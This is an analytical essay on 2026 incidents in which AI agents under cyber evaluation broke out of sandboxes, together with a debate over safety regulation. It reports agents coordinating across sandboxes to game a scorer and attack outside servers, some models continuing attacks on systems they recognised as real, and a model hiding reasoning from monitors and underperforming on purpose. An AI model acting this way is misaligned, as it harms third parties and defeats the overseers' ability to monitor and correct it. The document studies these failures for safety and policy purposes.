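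The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on a sandbox with flaws nobody knew about. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes a review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer.

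According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

People and software at OpenAI had noticed the agents' behavior several times before the company stopped them:

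- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp what this meant.
- On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On July 5 another alert led responders to rebuild the service that the agents had compromised. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.
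- On July 19 a third alert led OpenAI to stop the test. The break-in had ended six days earlier, and Hugging Face had already announced it.

Detection worked, at least in part, more than six weeks before the break-in, but nobody had both the knowledge and the authority to act on it. Detection and response are complements, and better detection would have been little help to the person who decided on June 27 to let the test continue.

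Several safeguards that OpenAI uses elsewhere weren't running on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports how well they might have done:

- Its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.
- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones.
- The instructions and software that surround ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

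If these claims are right, more than one safeguard might have prevented the break-in, and none of them was indispensable on this path to harm. This is the best evidence in the four cases that safeguards can replace one another, but it relies on hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitor to catch these particular behaviors after it knew what had happened.

The hundredfold reduction applies to each agent separately, so the risk from a large group can still be substantial. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 100 chance of starting an attack, and the others will join in once one starts, an attack is almost certain. If each agent's chance falls to 1 in 10,000, there is still an 11 percent chance of an attack.

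The agents also did not behave independently, even though OpenAI had given them separate sandboxes. Some refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But one agent that had paused because the attack looked unauthorized carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which made the board a shared cause of failure.

Removing the tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, or rewarding agents for giving up on them, might also have helped, and either safeguard would have taken much less work. There were 198 such tasks out of 898, and some may be impossible. They made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now trains models to stop safely when a task is broken.

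### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, about 1 in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

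The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and nobody had noticed until the review in July. The two organizations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed either. In the worst case, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic's safeguard had failed, but the site hosting the software limited the damage by automatically removing it about an hour later.

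Alignment took the place of containment in only one of the three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. An internal research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though it had already broken in. Anthropic thinks this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the three incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

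Anthropic admitted a month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment. It paused its outside partners' cyber tests and, briefly, its own. It then moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen and ends the task. Partners must now check before each test that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the tasks are solvable, and tell the model what is off limits.

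Anthropic had many of the right safeguards before the incidents. In April it had begun a company-wide security effort that eventually involved about 150 product engineers, and it was already monitoring its internal coding agents. By its own account, this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. OpenAI's monitoring had also left out the test that went wrong. At both companies, evaluation, itself a safeguard, had created a new path to harm because measuring a model's full ability meant removing other safeguards.

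Anthropic also ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment. Its quality checks are meant to catch training environments that reward cheating, and it trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave as much. Because another AI simulated the outside world, the tests don't show what would happen in a real network, but they suggest that removing such environments from training prevents some of the behavior that sandboxes have to contain.

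The company had already acted on such a warning in February, when it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. Sam Bowman's bumpers plan calls for roughly this response.

### Two versions of Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, involved no known accident, but one safeguard became weaker while another improved. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text.

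OpenAI responds that Astra also behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the Hugging Face case, that checks whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is hard or impossible. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools.

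Better alignment can make up for weaker monitoring, but fewer flags are poor evidence of better alignment when the monitors may be catching less. The Hugging Face test is more convincing because an attack on the wrong target is visible whatever the model writes. But even a perfect score doesn't show that a model never fails, because a model that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 trials in a row.

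The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Testing before release had missed the long-running model's behavior, but this time it found the problem. Alignment had failed, so OpenAI relied on withholding the model instead. Astra had received a perfect score a few weeks earlier, which is a reason not to assume that one model's good results will carry over to its successor.

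In November, Business Standard relayed an Axios report that some unreleased models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly discussing whether to release their most capable models. These claims come second-hand from unnamed sources, so they are much weaker evidence than the test results for Astra. If they are true, they undermine OpenAI's claim about what monitoring would have achieved at Hugging Face. Agents there wrote down their plans, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

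### The cases side by side

| Case | What failed | What detected it | What took its place | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Tests before use, and the sandbox | Limited use under supervision | A pause, then more training and monitoring of whole runs | Results posted publicly against instructions |
| Hugging Face | Sandbox, alignment and response to alerts | Hugging Face, and security alerts at OpenAI | A shutdown, then stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring | Credentials, data and code taken; OpenAI's own systems compromised |
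| Anthropic's tests | Containment, left open by mistake | A review of old transcripts | The model's own judgment in one incident; later a pause and new layers | Three organizations breached |
| GPT-6 Astra | Monitoring, in part | Tests designed to measure it | Better alignment and wider monitoring | None reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment | Tests before release | Restraint | None reported |

No single measure appears in every row of the table, though some form of detection does. That doesn't prove detection is indispensable, because a table like this can only include failures that someone detected. It also leaves out safeguards that worked without anyone noticing.

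The companies also wrote most of the record. OpenAI chose the period that METR and Redwood examined, July 7 to 13, and the effectiveness of its safeguards was outside the scope of their review. The review therefore doesn't independently test the claim that a monitor would have caught the agents in time. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's 2026 copy of the full review. They took no payment, but they didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. One reader of the copy on LessWrong criticized OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

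METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies, so the four well-described cases may not be typical. None of the four was a catastrophe, and being able to replace stolen credentials doesn't show that a company could recover from something worse.

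### Whether restraint was what remained

OpenAI stopped work repeatedly that summer. On July 20 it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI then announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, as the company later reported in *Path to Astra*.

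OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an incident on September 20, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access. OpenAI halted that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

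In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the misbehavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

When other safeguards failed, companies could still hold back, but most of the pauses served to give them time for repairs. OpenAI restored its research workloads one by one as they met new security requirements, and Anthropic restarted most of its training once it had built a new classifier. Restraint provided protection while work was stopped, but afterwards the repaired safeguards had to provide it. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. GPT-6.1 Astra is the exception, since OpenAI held back the release itself.

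The August pause wasn't purely a response to failure, either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra posed a Critical cybersecurity risk, the level at which its policy called for a pause.

Restraint can fail in much the same ways as other safeguards. On June 27, the staff on call chose not to use it. Restraint also depends on the company knowing what it is running. By July 23, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but it then found another version, which it shut down on July 29.

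Nobody can say what would have happened if OpenAI had kept going in August or September. The closest comparison comes from the Hugging Face case. The test continued after the June 27 alert, and two weeks later agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the test after the July 19 alert and has reported no further intrusion there. That favors stopping, but a pause wasn't enough in early July. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber tests before it knew whether the repairs were good enough, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

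## Whether rules should name the safeguard or the result

If OpenAI could misjudge its own repairs, an outsider would probably find it even harder to tell whether a new safeguard is good enough. Safeguards may be replaceable in principle even when a regulator cannot check that a particular replacement is as good as the original. People who write AI rules therefore have to decide how much choice to leave to developers.

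A prescriptive rule requires a particular safeguard, while a result-based rule sets an outcome and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A building code can require steel fire doors of a certain thickness or accept any door that holds back a fire for an hour. An AI rule could require companies to encrypt their models' weights or to keep the chance of theft below 1 in 1,000 a year. The US nuclear regulator moved from requiring a containment building toward limiting radioactive releases when it accepted functional containment.

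### How aviation approves a substitute

US aviation rules prescribe many measures, but a manufacturer that can't comply literally may use something else that provides an "equivalent level of safety". The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) tells staff at the Federal Aviation Administration how to handle such a request:

1. The manufacturer makes the request and supplies the data. It has to identify compensating features, such as a design change, an operating limit or extra equipment.
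2. The FAA office in charge of the project writes a paper that sets out the manufacturer's position and the agency's.
3. The part of the FAA responsible for the relevant standards compares the paper with similar ones from other projects and decides whether to approve it.
4. The FAA publishes a memorandum that names the rule and explains why the compensating features are equivalent. It must approve this memorandum before it approves the design.

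The manufacturer has to make the case, and the FAA decides. Anyone can then read the reasoning, including competitors who want to know what the agency will accept. The memorandum also records which features have to stay in place for the aircraft to remain safe.

For space launches, the FAA's *Equivalent level of safety* (2020) requires applicants to show "clearly and convincingly" that an alternative method is equally safe. It allows no substitute for some requirements, including the limits on how much risk a launch may pose to the public, so a launch company can propose a different method only if it still meets those limits.

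Requiring strict proof that a substitute works can block a better safeguard. Suppose a rule requires a specific monitor, which misses 1 attack in 100, and a developer wants to use a different one. The regulator accepts the substitute only if it catches every attack in a test. Under that standard, the regulator could reject a monitor that misses fewer attacks than the required one.

| Attacks the substitute really misses | Chance it passes a test of 50 attacks | Chance it passes a test of 300 attacks |
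|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 74% |
| 1 in 100, the same as the original | 61% | 5% |
| 2 in 100 | 36% | 0.2% |

A monitor twice as bad as the original passes the short test more than a third of the time. The long test almost always rejects it, but also rejects 95 percent of monitors that are exactly as good as the original. To pass reliably, a substitute has to be much better than the measure it replaces. The regulator could allow a few misses in a far larger test, which would be fairer but more expensive. All of this assumes that the test attacks resemble real ones, which is harder to establish for an AI monitor than for an aircraft part.

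### What the AI rules insist on

| Rule | What it treats as non-negotiable | What binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Evaluation, security objectives and, with exceptions, outside evaluation | Signing is voluntary, but the law behind the code is binding |
| Illinois SB 315 | An annual audit | State legislation |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | A voluntary promise |
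| OpenAI's framework | Evaluation before release, and no release if the remaining risk is too high | The company's own policy, written partly to meet legal requirements |

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing AI has to the FAA's procedure. Companies can sign the code as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models.

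The chapter pairs each security objective with a measure. For example, a company runs a model in a sandbox to reduce the risk that the model copies itself out of the company's systems, and encrypts stored weights to protect them. The company must meet each objective, but it may use a different measure to do so if it justifies the choice in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

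The code is less strict about other safeguards. It lets the company choose whatever is appropriate and gives examples, such as filtering training data, monitoring requests or admitting only vetted users at first.

The code requires companies to test their models with methods that are at least state of the art, and to check how well their safeguards hold up under attack. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the full process or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

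This procedure is weaker than the FAA's in two ways. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the code doesn't require the company to get the office's approval before release. The company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to match a level of safety that someone else set. The AI company has to justify its criteria, but it may express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate".

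A company can even replace signing the code with other evidence that it complies with the law. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so the European Commission expects it to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the law's transparency and copyright requirements, according to a statement quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects such documents. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) conclude that the code's success depends on political will and on institutions' capacity to enforce it.

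The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has less force. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord makes outside checking essential, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a common testing method.

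The accord also names one result. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise that their models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Earlier that year, models from two of the signers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had hacked or accessed technical systems in unintended ways.

Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits, so a developer can't substitute another form of assurance. But models can change a lot between audits. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month apart, and the two behaved very differently in tests. An auditor who had visited in September could have approved the company's arrangements without seeing the model that failed.

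Developers' frameworks vary more. The METR review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them. Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine said when or how often the company would evaluate its models, and eight gave conditions for halting development. All twelve included measures against misuse of released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. The ability to update the policy limits how much the other provisions can guarantee, because a company can remove a commitment it once treated as essential, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

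OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework has models evaluated before deployment but leaves the choice of safeguards open. It counts a risk as severe if, for example, one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It leaves OpenAI to judge how likely such an incident may be.

In the framework, OpenAI also says that for harmful manipulation, such as running an influence campaign, it believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible, because the harm depends on what many users do over time. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the monitoring is as good as the tests it would replace.

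### The case for naming the measure

An inspector can find out fairly quickly whether a company encrypts its stored weights, but finding out whether the company has made theft unlikely enough takes much longer and may be impossible.

Named measures also leave less room for choosing the cheapest claim of equivalence. Suppose the developer in the monitoring example builds five cheap monitors, each of which misses 2 attacks in 100. It puts all five through the test of 50 attacks and tells the regulator only about one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is

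1 − (1 − 0.36)⁵ ≈ 0.9,

so the developer will very probably get a worse monitor approved, and every number it reports will be true. With the test of 300 attacks, the chance is only about 1 percent. A regulator can also defend itself by running the test or by requiring the developer to report every failed attempt.

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe a related problem in development economics. Governments sometimes copy the form of a successful institution without its function, which they call isomorphic mimicry. The term comes from biology, where a harmless snake may gain protection by looking like a venomous one. A government might satisfy donors by passing a model law on public contracts and setting up an agency to enforce it, while officials continue to award contracts as they did before.

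Developers can also copy the form of a safety argument, which is a reason to worry about flexible rules. In November 2025, METR published a fill-in-the-blanks template for a safety framework, with example wording, based mainly on the EU code. METR states that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". Yet a company that filled in the blanks would have a document that looks much like a serious safety policy.

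But mimicry is at least as big a problem for rules that name safeguards, because a safeguard can be in place without working. An inspector who visited OpenAI in late June 2026 with a checklist would have found a sandbox, security alerts and staff on call. All three were in place when the staff advised that the test could continue. To learn whether they worked, the inspector would have had to trigger an alert and see whether anyone stopped the test. The White House accord comes closer to this, since outside auditors are supposed to assess whether controls operate as intended. The value of their assessments will depend on whether they run such drills or only read the paperwork.

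### The case for setting the result

Rules that list specific safeguards become outdated quickly. In 2025, a legislator could reasonably have required developers to monitor their models' chains of thought. But by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought. Developers could have fully complied with such a law while their monitors caught less and less.

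Samwald and colleagues tried to avoid this by requiring the "state of the art", which changes as methods improve. Companies also have to review their frameworks at least once a year, and the code suggests that they tell the AI Office if a model's chain of thought becomes harder for people to read. Requiring the state of the art keeps the rule current but makes compliance harder to check, because someone has to decide what the state of the art is, and in a field this small that will often be the developers.

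Regulators in older industries have also had to loosen fixed rules. For example, the FAA's *Equivalent Safety Provisions for Fuel Tank System Fault Tolerance Evaluations (SFAR 88)* (2002) amended a fuel tank rule that had not allowed manufacturers to use equivalent measures.

A safeguard that a rule requires by name can add to the danger, as evaluation did in the 2026 break-ins. The EU code requires companies to give their testers access, where appropriate, to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures. It also tells companies to secure these tests, but under a rule that required only that a test take place, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack would have counted as compliance.

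Result-based rules work only if someone can measure the result. A regulator could limit how often a company's agents enter systems without permission and count the cases, provided the company's logs are complete. This doesn't work for catastrophes, because any acceptable limit would be too low to check by counting.

The FAA's procedure and the security part of the EU code each name a default measure but let a company replace it if the company can justify the replacement. This avoids a strict choice between naming the safeguard and naming the result, and it seems the most sensible arrangement for AI too, at least where the safeguard's job is specific enough to test. How well it works depends on who judges the replacement. The FAA's procedure has a large advantage here because the agency must approve the replacement before the company uses it.

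### Whether culture matters more than rules

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, thinks this debate overlooks culture. He led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Robinson writes that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws."

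By this he means that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake doesn't lead to disaster. As far as he knows, in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that the core of the criticism was correct, because AI hasn't adopted enough safety engineering from other fields.

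Culture is a safeguard in a broad sense, because a company can take steps to improve it. Samwald and colleagues treat it as one. In their code, they ask companies to promote a healthy "risk culture" and list signs of it, such as staff who are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against those who report risks to the authorities.

A company's culture affects how often its other safeguards work, whereas a sandbox blocks a path to harm directly. Suppose two companies have the same three safeguards: a test, a monitor whose alerts people read, and a reviewer who can veto a training run. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 10 at the careful company and half the time at the careless one. If the failures are independent within each company, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000 at the careful company and 1 time in 8 at the careless one. A rule that named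 the three safeguards would treat the two companies the same.

This makes culture look more like a condition that safeguards depend on, though some depend on it less than others. Encryption protects stored weights even when nobody is paying attention. A training run that pauses automatically when nobody acknowledges an alert requires less diligence than one that keeps going. Automatic measures can therefore partly replace a good culture, but people still have to install them and resist switching them off when they get in the way.

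Mowshowitz goes further than Robinson and writes that without a strong safety culture "there is no hope", because people who are determined to game a rule will find a way. If he is right, culture is indispensable, but the claim is hard to test. Outsiders mostly learn about a company's culture after something goes wrong, and if every incident counts as proof of a bad culture, no incident can count against the claim. It helps to specify the signs of a good culture in advance. Robinson's point about hiring provides one, since anyone with access to staff records can count the engineers from aviation and nuclear power. But a company can fake this sign too, by hiring such engineers and ignoring them.

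A good culture isn't enough, either. Robinson told the journalist Ezra Klein that alignment is a problem of science, not effort, because "we don't know how" to do it, and careful staff can't apply a method that nobody has found. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with working hard on its safety culture, but its models also broke into three organizations' systems. He thinks even the culture Robinson wants wouldn't be enough for superintelligence.

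Robinson's argument doesn't make rules less necessary either. A regulator can test a monitor, if imperfectly, but it has to infer a company's culture from surveys, interviews and past behavior. A company's assurance that its people are careful is therefore harder to check than almost anything else it could offer. The industries he admires don't rely on such assurances. Even if an aircraft manufacturer has excellent engineers, the FAA asks for their data before it lets them replace a required part.
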